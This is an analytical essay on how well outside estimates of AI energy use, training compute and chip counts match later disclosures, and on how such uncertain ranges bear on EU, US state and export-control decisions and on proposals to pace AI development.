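10¹⁴ FLOP ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 0.1) × 1,500 watts × 0.7 ≈ 1,060 watt-seconds ≈ 0.3 Wh

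In a June 2025 blog post quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate, but Epoch AI had deliberately chosen assumptions that would make its result too high. For example, it used 500 tokens, when a study of chatbot conversations had found an average of about 260. Something must have offset this, possibly queries with long inputs, which Epoch AI had put at 2.5 Wh for 10,000 tokens. If such queries made up one in twenty, they would add about 0.12 Wh to the average.

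Altman also didn't explain what the figure covers, and coverage can make a large difference. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini app used 0.24 Wh in May 2025 counting idle machines, host computers and cooling, but 0.10 Wh on a narrower definition. Both figures are medians, not averages, and are for a different product from ChatGPT, so they support Epoch AI's estimate only roughly. Epoch AI's current estimate of about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply is also hard to compare with the earlier figures, because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model.

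The date of an estimate matters even more. Elsworth and colleagues reported that Google's energy use per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year, which puts it at about 8 Wh in May 2024. The 2023 estimate of 3 Wh per ChatGPT query looks nine times too high when compared with a 2025 disclosure. Epoch AI thinks it was a real overestimate, mainly because it assumed replies of 2,000 tokens, but some of the gap reflects better models and chips.

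The estimate in the last row of the table was far too high. In *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use*, hauntsaninja criticised a Washington Post figure that works out at 140 Wh for a 100-word email. That is about 400 times Altman's average, and the blogger puts the error at about 1,000 times because an average query produces more than 100 words. A ceiling on total power use would have exposed the error without Altman's figure. ChatGPT was handling about a billion messages a day in early 2025. At 140 Wh each, they would have needed 5.8 gigawatts around the clock, almost ten times the capacity that OpenAI has since reported for the end of 2024.

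### The training of DeepSeek-R1

Tests of training-compute estimates are rare. The best one concerns R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning to its earlier V3 model. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* cites an estimate by Ege Erdil that this stage took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. In September 2025 DeepSeek said training R1 cost $294,000, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. That is too little to include the training of V3, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, so the two figures cover roughly the same work, and Erdil's cost estimate was about 3.4 times the disclosed one.

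DeepSeek's figure also allows a rough check of the operations. At $2 per chip-hour, $294,000 pays for 147,000 chip-hours. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* put the chips' peak 8-bit speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and the utilisation in V3's pre-training at 23%. With those values:

147,000 × 3,600 seconds × 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.23 ≈ 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP

Utilisation is usually lower in reinforcement learning. If it were 5%, the total would be 4 × 10²² FLOP and the estimate would be 15 times too high. The number of active parameters was public, so the error probably came from the guess that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during training.

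Such errors can spread to other estimates. Epoch AI suggested R1 as a possible baseline for the compute behind OpenAI's o1 because the two models had similar benchmark scores. An o1 estimate made that way would include the error in the R1 estimate, plus any error from real differences between the models.

### Scoring a set of ranges

An estimator's 90% ranges are *well calibrated* if they contain the true value 90% of the time. Checking this takes many cases. With ten independent ranges, a well-calibrated estimator has a 26% chance of getting eight or fewer right, while an overconfident one whose ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time has a 15% chance of getting at least nine right. With 50 ranges, the overconfident estimator would have less than a 0.1% chance of getting at least 45 right.

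The ranges also have to be independent, but Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all draw on its analysis of chip sales, so one mistake there could make several of them wrong at once.

Nobody can score the table this way, because none of its entries had a 90% range set before the disclosure. Estimates of compute spending and chip sales were within 20% of the official figures, though they drew on leaks and on the disclosure itself. The one training estimate was off by more than a factor of three.

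Counting hits also rewards very wide ranges. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (October 2023) estimated that smugglers could bring thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year into China if they tried. Its simulations gave anywhere from hundreds to hundreds of thousands. Later estimates for 2024 had central values of 136,000 and 169,000 chips. If those are about right, the narrower estimate was too low and the simulated range was correct, but a range spanning a factor of about 1,000 was unlikely to miss. The numbers were good enough for CNAS's main purpose, which was to indicate that large-scale smuggling was plausible.

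A revenue forecast passed almost as easily. In early 2026 Epoch AI projected that Anthropic's revenue could overtake OpenAI's by the middle of the year. gu-log's *Epoch Data* (2026) gives the 90% range for the crossover as February 2026 to April 2027. About four months into the year, Anthropic reported annualized revenue of $30 billion, against about $24 billion for OpenAI, according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*. The two companies count revenue slightly differently, but the crossover probably fell within the range. The range covered 14 months and started around the time of publication, so only a long delay could have made the forecast fail. The reasoning behind it was less accurate, because Epoch AI had warned that extending Anthropic's tenfold annual growth was aggressive, and the company then more than tripled its revenue in four months.

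The *interval score* penalises both misses and width. For a 90% range from L to U on a log scale,

score = ln(U ÷ L) + 20 × ln(m)

where m is the factor by which the truth lies outside the range, or 1 if it lies inside. Lower is better. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% chance of a miss, and with that weight an estimator gets the best score on average by reporting honest 5th and 95th percentiles. A range of ×3 either way that contains the truth scores 2.2, and one of ×31 scores 6.9. A range of ×1.5 that misses by a further factor of 1.5 scores 8.9, worse than either.

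For R1, a range extending a factor of 3 either side of $1 million would have just missed the true figure and scored 4.7. Widening it to a factor of 10 would have captured the figure and scored 4.6. The two ranges were about equally good, but counting hits would treat only the wider one as a success.

### Why the record may flatter the method

Companies choose most of what they disclose and have reasons to publish numbers that make them look good. Google released its energy figure after it had fallen 33-fold in a year, when it was lower than many outside estimates. If Google had published the previous year's figure of 8 Wh, the same estimates would have looked too low.

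Companies also tend to disclose the quantities that are easiest to estimate. A share sale forces a company to publish its spending, which is the figure journalists most often obtain in advance. Anthropic's accounts left out its capacity and chip mix, and the company at first blacked out even its total computing commitments, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reported. Outside figures for that total ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion at the time, and the company gave $900.9 billion two weeks later. The outside figures can't be scored against the company's or each other, because they all cover different contracts and treat optional spending differently.

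Only OpenAI has published capacity figures for several years. Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind rests on guesses about Google's chips that no disclosure has confirmed or contradicted. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that final training runs took up a minority of OpenAI's R&D compute spending. Filings from MiniMax and Z.ai were consistent with the same pattern at those companies, but the cost of the final runs was still an outside estimate in all three cases.

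There may never be an official figure for a concealed quantity. Analysts were able to check their wartime estimates of German tank production because Germany lost and its records survived. So far, analysts have compared estimates of chip smuggling only with other estimates, such as Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and Malaysian trade records.

Selective disclosure can make a track record look much better than it is. Suppose an estimator publishes 100 ranges, each meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. If companies later disclose 20 of the true values and 18 fall inside their ranges, the estimator looks perfectly calibrated. But if the other 80 ranges concern better-hidden quantities and contain the truth only 60% of the time, the real success rate is 66 out of 100. An estimator should therefore set the width of a range from past errors on the same kind of quantity. The 7% error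 on Anthropic's spending does not justify a narrow range for a closed model's compute, because the nearest precedent for that is the R1 estimate, which was off by a factor of 3.4.

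## Using a range in a policy decision

A range wide enough to allow for past errors can still settle a question, because its width matters only if different values within it would lead to different decisions. For GPT-6 Astra, the reported chips and training time imply about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's widest confidence grade would extend the range by a factor of 31 in each direction. The chance that the model exceeded the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would still be 98%, so a regulator would gain almost nothing from a narrower range.

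### The probability at which to act

Width matters much more near a threshold. Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a law applies above 10²⁶. If the estimate is lognormal, with a middle value of m and a 90% range of ×k either way, the chance that the true figure exceeds a threshold T is

chance = 1 − Φ(1.645 × ln(T ÷ m) ÷ ln k)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a range of ×3, z is 1.645 × 0.916 ÷ 1.099, or 1.37, and the chance is 8.5%.

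| 90% range | Chance of exceeding 10²⁶ | Chance of exceeding 10²⁵ | Ratio of costs at which a 10²⁶ inquiry breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| ×3 either way | 8.5% | 98% | 11 to 1 |
| ×10 either way | 26% | 84% | 3 to 1 |
| ×31 either way | 33% | 75% | 2 to 1 |

A wider range raises the probability that a model estimated below a threshold is above it, and lowers that probability for a model estimated above the threshold, moving both towards 50%.

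The last column compares the costs of two mistakes. If N is the cost of an inquiry into a model that turns out to be below the threshold, and M is the cost of missing a model above it, an inquiry is worthwhile when

chance > N ÷ (N + M)

If missing a model is nine times as bad as opening a needless inquiry, the cut-off is 10%. A regulator would then open an inquiry into this model with a range of ×10 but not with a range of ×3. If missing a model is only twice as bad, the cut-off is 33.3%, and even the widest range gives a probability just below that.

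Setting the two costs is a political judgement, and someone other than the estimator should make it. An estimator who knows the cut-off can easily drift towards a range that gives the preferred answer.

The harm from missing a model also depends on how far above the threshold it is. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶, so missing it does little harm. Missing one at 5 × 10²⁶ could be more serious. The example model has an 11% chance of being above 5 × 10²⁶ if the range is ×31, but less than a 0.01% chance if the range is ×3. Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Epoch AI points out that some uses of compute, such as training a model to reason, improve a model much more per operation than others.

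Someone who distrusts the probabilities altogether can use *minimax regret*, which means choosing the option whose worst possible mistake is least serious. If the evidence allows values on both sides of the threshold, this rule favours an inquiry whenever M is larger than N. But when companies disclose little, the evidence allows values on both sides for more models than any regulator could investigate.

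### When better evidence is worth buying

A regulator can use the same costs to decide how much to spend on narrowing a range. Suppose a needless inquiry costs €1 million and a missed case €9 million, and the example model has a range of ×10. Opening an inquiry has an expected loss of about €0.74 million, because there is a 74% chance it is needless. Doing nothing has an expected loss of €2.3 million. The regulator should therefore open the inquiry, unless it can first learn the true figure for less than €0.74 million.

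A study that only narrowed the range to ×3 would be worth less, about €0.42 million. It would change the regulator's decision in roughly half of the possible outcomes, where the new estimate would be low enough for the regulator to drop the inquiry. In the others, the inquiry would go ahead as planned.

For a model estimated at 10²⁴ FLOP with the same range of ×10, the chance of exceeding 10²⁶ is about 0.05%, and even perfect information would be worth only about €4,500. Research money should therefore go to cases near the cut-off. The cheapest way to get evidence is often to write to the company and ask for its figure. A letter has a much lower N than a full inquiry, so it makes sense at a much lower probability.

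### The European Union's threshold

The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP and requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that the notification must include the compute estimate and the method behind it. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, says that the duty to notify can apply before training has finished and that a developer who disputes the presumption has to rebut it.

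Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) let developers use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Developers should also document their assumptions and uncertainties. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission intends to follow them in its enforcement, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these duties on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

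If a developer's own compute figure has a 30% margin of error, it is enough to tell whether a model is above or below a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold unless the figure lies between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside estimate that could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction is inconclusive over a wider range, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An outsider's estimate may also cover the wrong compute. The guidelines count compute used to generate non-public synthetic training data, including samples the developer discarded. They exclude compute used for safety testing, failed experiments and training a larger model that the new one is trained to imitate.

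Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 10 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. But suppose half of those tokens were synthetic, and a model of the same size generated ten samples for each one kept. Generating those 50 trillion tokens, at two operations per parameter per token, would add 10²⁵ FLOP. The total that counts under the law would then be 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which no one could work out from the published parameter and token counts alone.

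*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's research centre, recommends that developers report two estimates of training compute, one from hardware and one from the model's size and data. If both are within 30% of the true value, as the guidelines define that margin, the larger can be at most about 1.9 times the smaller. A bigger gap would mean that at least one estimate is outside that margin.

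The study also advised raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, because the current one covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. A regulator with that many models and a small staff has less time for each. Needless inquiries then take time that other models need, so the regulator should require a higher probability before it acts.

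The threshold could instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning found that a limit at a tenth of the largest run would cover a median of only 14 to 16 new models a year. But outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a model exceeds the threshold, because they would have to estimate the threshold too. If the largest run's compute is uncertain by a factor of 10 and the model's by a factor of 3, the ratio between them is uncertain by a factor of about 13.

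### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Their strictest requirements, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Revenue is usually easier to estimate than compute, so it makes sense to check it first. If a start-up clearly earns less than $500 million, the range on its compute can't affect whether it has to publish a framework. OpenAI and Anthropic obviously meet the revenue test, so only their compute is in question. One range can also bear on two laws. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate, 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is just above the EU's threshold, and the high end, 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is just below the American one.

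The number of models covered is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one.

### Why an outside estimate can't prove a breach

A well-documented outside estimate would be a reasonable basis for starting an inquiry with a model's developer. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the compute threshold, and may do so after an alert from its scientific panel.

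A penalty needs more evidence than an outside estimate of compute. The developer's legal duty depends on the Commission's definition of compute, which includes items that outsiders can't see. It also depends on when the developer knew that the model would cross the threshold, which can't be determined from an estimate of operations. Even a 98% probability depends partly on ranges that somebody chose, and a company could reasonably ask a court to examine the company's training logs instead.

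Some of the proposed triggers are weak as well. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. But compute estimates based on benchmark scores can be off by a factor of five, and by more for reasoning models. A developer that trains more efficiently would also look just like one that underreports. Other checks in the same study could provide better confirmation, such as protected channels for whistleblowers and cloud companies' records of customers' compute use, though regulators may need new legal powers to get those records.

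### Export licences

A range for China's compute settles some licensing questions and leaves others open. Suppose the United States refused any sale that would add more than 10% to the compute available to China, which ChinaTalk put at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e. This rule is invented, but it shows how the range works:

| Proposed sale | Addition if China has 4.8 million | Addition if China has 1.8 million | Decision |
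|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 2% | 6% | Approve |
| 250,000 H100e | 5% | 14% | Depends on the true total |
| 500,000 H100e | 10.4% | 28% | Refuse |

Only sales between 180,000 and 480,000 H100e would justify paying for a better estimate.

Which chips officials count can matter as much as how uncertain the total is. If they left out the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, adding up the ends of ChinaTalk's other ranges would give about 1.1 to 3.0 million H100e. A sale of 150,000 H100e would add 3% to 8% to the total that includes rented chips, so officials would approve it at either end of the range. It would add 5% to 13% to the total without them, which would leave the decision unsettled. Officials therefore have to decide what they are trying to limit before an estimator can help them.

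Epoch AI's range for smuggled compute runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. Even the low end is more compute than Epoch estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2024, which suggests that smuggling is large enough to deserve attention. But the range doesn't show which new enforcement measure would work, and narrowing it wouldn't help.

### Slowing AI development

Proposals to slow AI development, often called *pacing*, require a different figure, the share of a company's compute that goes to building more capable models. Total chip counts don't show this, because a company can own many chips and use most of them to serve customers. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes how Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers in September 2026 to coordinate a slowdown. Days later, the company published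 measurements that could support one, including how it divides its compute. It argued that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out itself. Anthropic called the figures conservative because, when compute helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work.

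The 6% covers one week and one part of the company's compute, so an outsider has to estimate the rest to convert it into a number of chips. If serving customers took at most 27% of Anthropic's compute, as Tom's Hardware's spending estimate suggests, and everything else was research, then safety work used 4.4% to 6% of the total. For a fleet of 1.7 million H100e, that is about 75,000 to 100,000 H100e. The true uncertainty is wider, because the fleet estimate is rough and July may not have been typical. Anthropic promises in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to give outside evaluators access to internal data so that they can monitor such figures.

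*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more complete system. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which hardware, for how long and with what model or data. The company would convert the chip-hours to a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would classify each job by whether it improves capabilities. Work that helps both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities work. The company would also estimate how much of its compute sat idle.

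The company would then publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its chip-conversion ratios and an estimated error rate. An outside auditor would verify the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want it published where false statements carry penalties, starting with the safety framework that SB 53 requires and moving later to financial filings or a dedicated regulation. In their invented example, pacing cuts the share of compute used for capabilities work from 66% to 20% and raises the share used for serving customers to 51%.

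Companies usually report the cost of serving customers separately from research, so outsiders should be able to see in the accounts that its share had risen from 27% to 51%. The accounts would not show whether the remaining research was about safety or capabilities, which is why the proposal needs logs and an auditor.

Each disclosure would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as not improving capabilities, chosen in proportion to their compute. If readers could recognise a misclassified project from its description, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one if the company had misclassified 10% of the compute in that category, and a 45% chance if it had misclassified 2%. Finding none in a sample of 30 would therefore rule out misclassification of more than about 10% with 95% confidence.

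Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a reported 20% could be 26%. That is accurate enough to distinguish a company that has slowed down from one at 66%, but not to enforce a limit of 22%.

The capabilities share alone can't show whether development has slowed. If the fleet stays the same size, cutting that share from 66% to 20% reduces capabilities compute by a factor of 3.3. But OpenAI's power capacity grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2025. At that pace, the company would regain its original capabilities compute in about a year while still reporting 20%. A pacing agreement therefore also needs to include total compute, which outsiders can already estimate reasonably well.

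OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Developers would set common limits based partly on pre-training loss, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In response, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's loss curve but noted drawbacks, including that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit and still make its models much more capable. A compute total that included reinforcement learning would at least reflect the additional training.

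### Who bears the cost of uncertainty

Suppose two companies each have a model estimated at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One has published its parameter and token counts, so its range is ×3. The other has published nothing, so its range is ×31. If an inquiry requires at least a 10% probability that a model exceeds the compute threshold, only the second company faces one, because its probability is 33%. That company almost certainly knows the actual figure and can end the inquiry by disclosing it. Supporters of acting on wide ranges see this incentive to disclose as the main benefit, because otherwise companies gain by saying as little as possible.

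The objection is that a range can be wide because nobody has studied the company. A small developer, or one that publishes only in Chinese, may have disclosed as much as its rivals but not been read by outsiders. Kumar and Manning warn that governments which underestimate how many models a threshold covers may burden too many companies. Acting when there is a 10% probability that a company is covered would also burden companies that aren't.

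When the estimate is above the threshold, companies have the opposite incentive, because a wider range lowers the probability that the model exceeds it. A model estimated at 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a 91% chance of exceeding 10²⁶ with a range of ×3, but only 67% with ×31. If a regulator required 90% before taking serious action, a company could avoid that action by withholding information, even though its model was probably covered.

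Governments can avoid most of the problems of deciding from a range by acting in stages. A wide range justifies a short request for the figure and the method behind it, which an honest company can answer with little effort. Unlike a lack of earlier research, a refusal to answer is evidence about the company itself. Heavier measures should wait until the government has the company's records. Governments could also collect the figures confidentially, as Chan and colleagues recommend for data on how companies divide their compute, and publish only industry-wide totals.

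Companies have a serious argument for confidentiality. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to reveal that its findings depended on redacted material, so readers at least know what kind of evidence they are missing. A single compute total would probably help a rival much less than the research details in such an assessment, but a breakdown by project could reveal a company's plans.

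Publishing outside estimates has a drawback, because people quote them without their ranges. The figure of 7 million "digital workers" at OpenAI is easier to repeat than its range of 400,000 to 300 million. Without published estimates, though, the public would have only the numbers that companies choose to release, and those are no more likely to come with a range. It is better to publish estimates in a form that makes the range hard to leave out, such as "between 1.25 and 2.2 million" instead of "1.74 million" with the range in a footnote.

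### What a usable estimate reports

A published estimate should make clear what it measures, which parts are evidence and which are guesses, and which decisions it can support. Existing guidelines and documentation already cover much of this. The Commission's guidelines ask developers for their assumptions and uncertainties, and Dean and Larsen ask for an error rate and chip-conversion ratios. In its documentation on chip users, Epoch AI states what it counts, logs changes and links to the models behind its figures. The table provides all of this information for Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute.

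| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity, scope and date | H100e available to OpenAI at the end of 2025, including rented chips but excluding those Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models |
| Middle value and 90% range | 1.74 million; 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Disclosed evidence | OpenAI's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts |
| Main guesses | The figure means IT power; OpenAI's mix of chips matched Nvidia's worldwide sales about three months earlier |
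| Largest source of uncertainty | Whether 1.9 gigawatts is IT power or facility power, closely followed by the time between a chip's sale and its use |
| Second method, and anything it shares with the first | 1.64 million from reported cloud spending; both methods use the same scale for comparing chips |
| Questions it settles | OpenAI had more than a million H100e (over 95% likely) |
| Questions it leaves open | Whether OpenAI had more than Google DeepMind (about 60% likely) |
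| What would change it | A statement from OpenAI about what its power figure covers, or a list of its chips |
| Calculation and revisions | Files that others can rerun, with dated changes |

Estimators most often leave out the two rows about questions, which a decision-maker should read first. Those rows also have to change when the decision changes. An estimate written to compare OpenAI with Google DeepMind may be no use for a decision about a legal threshold, even if every number in it is right.
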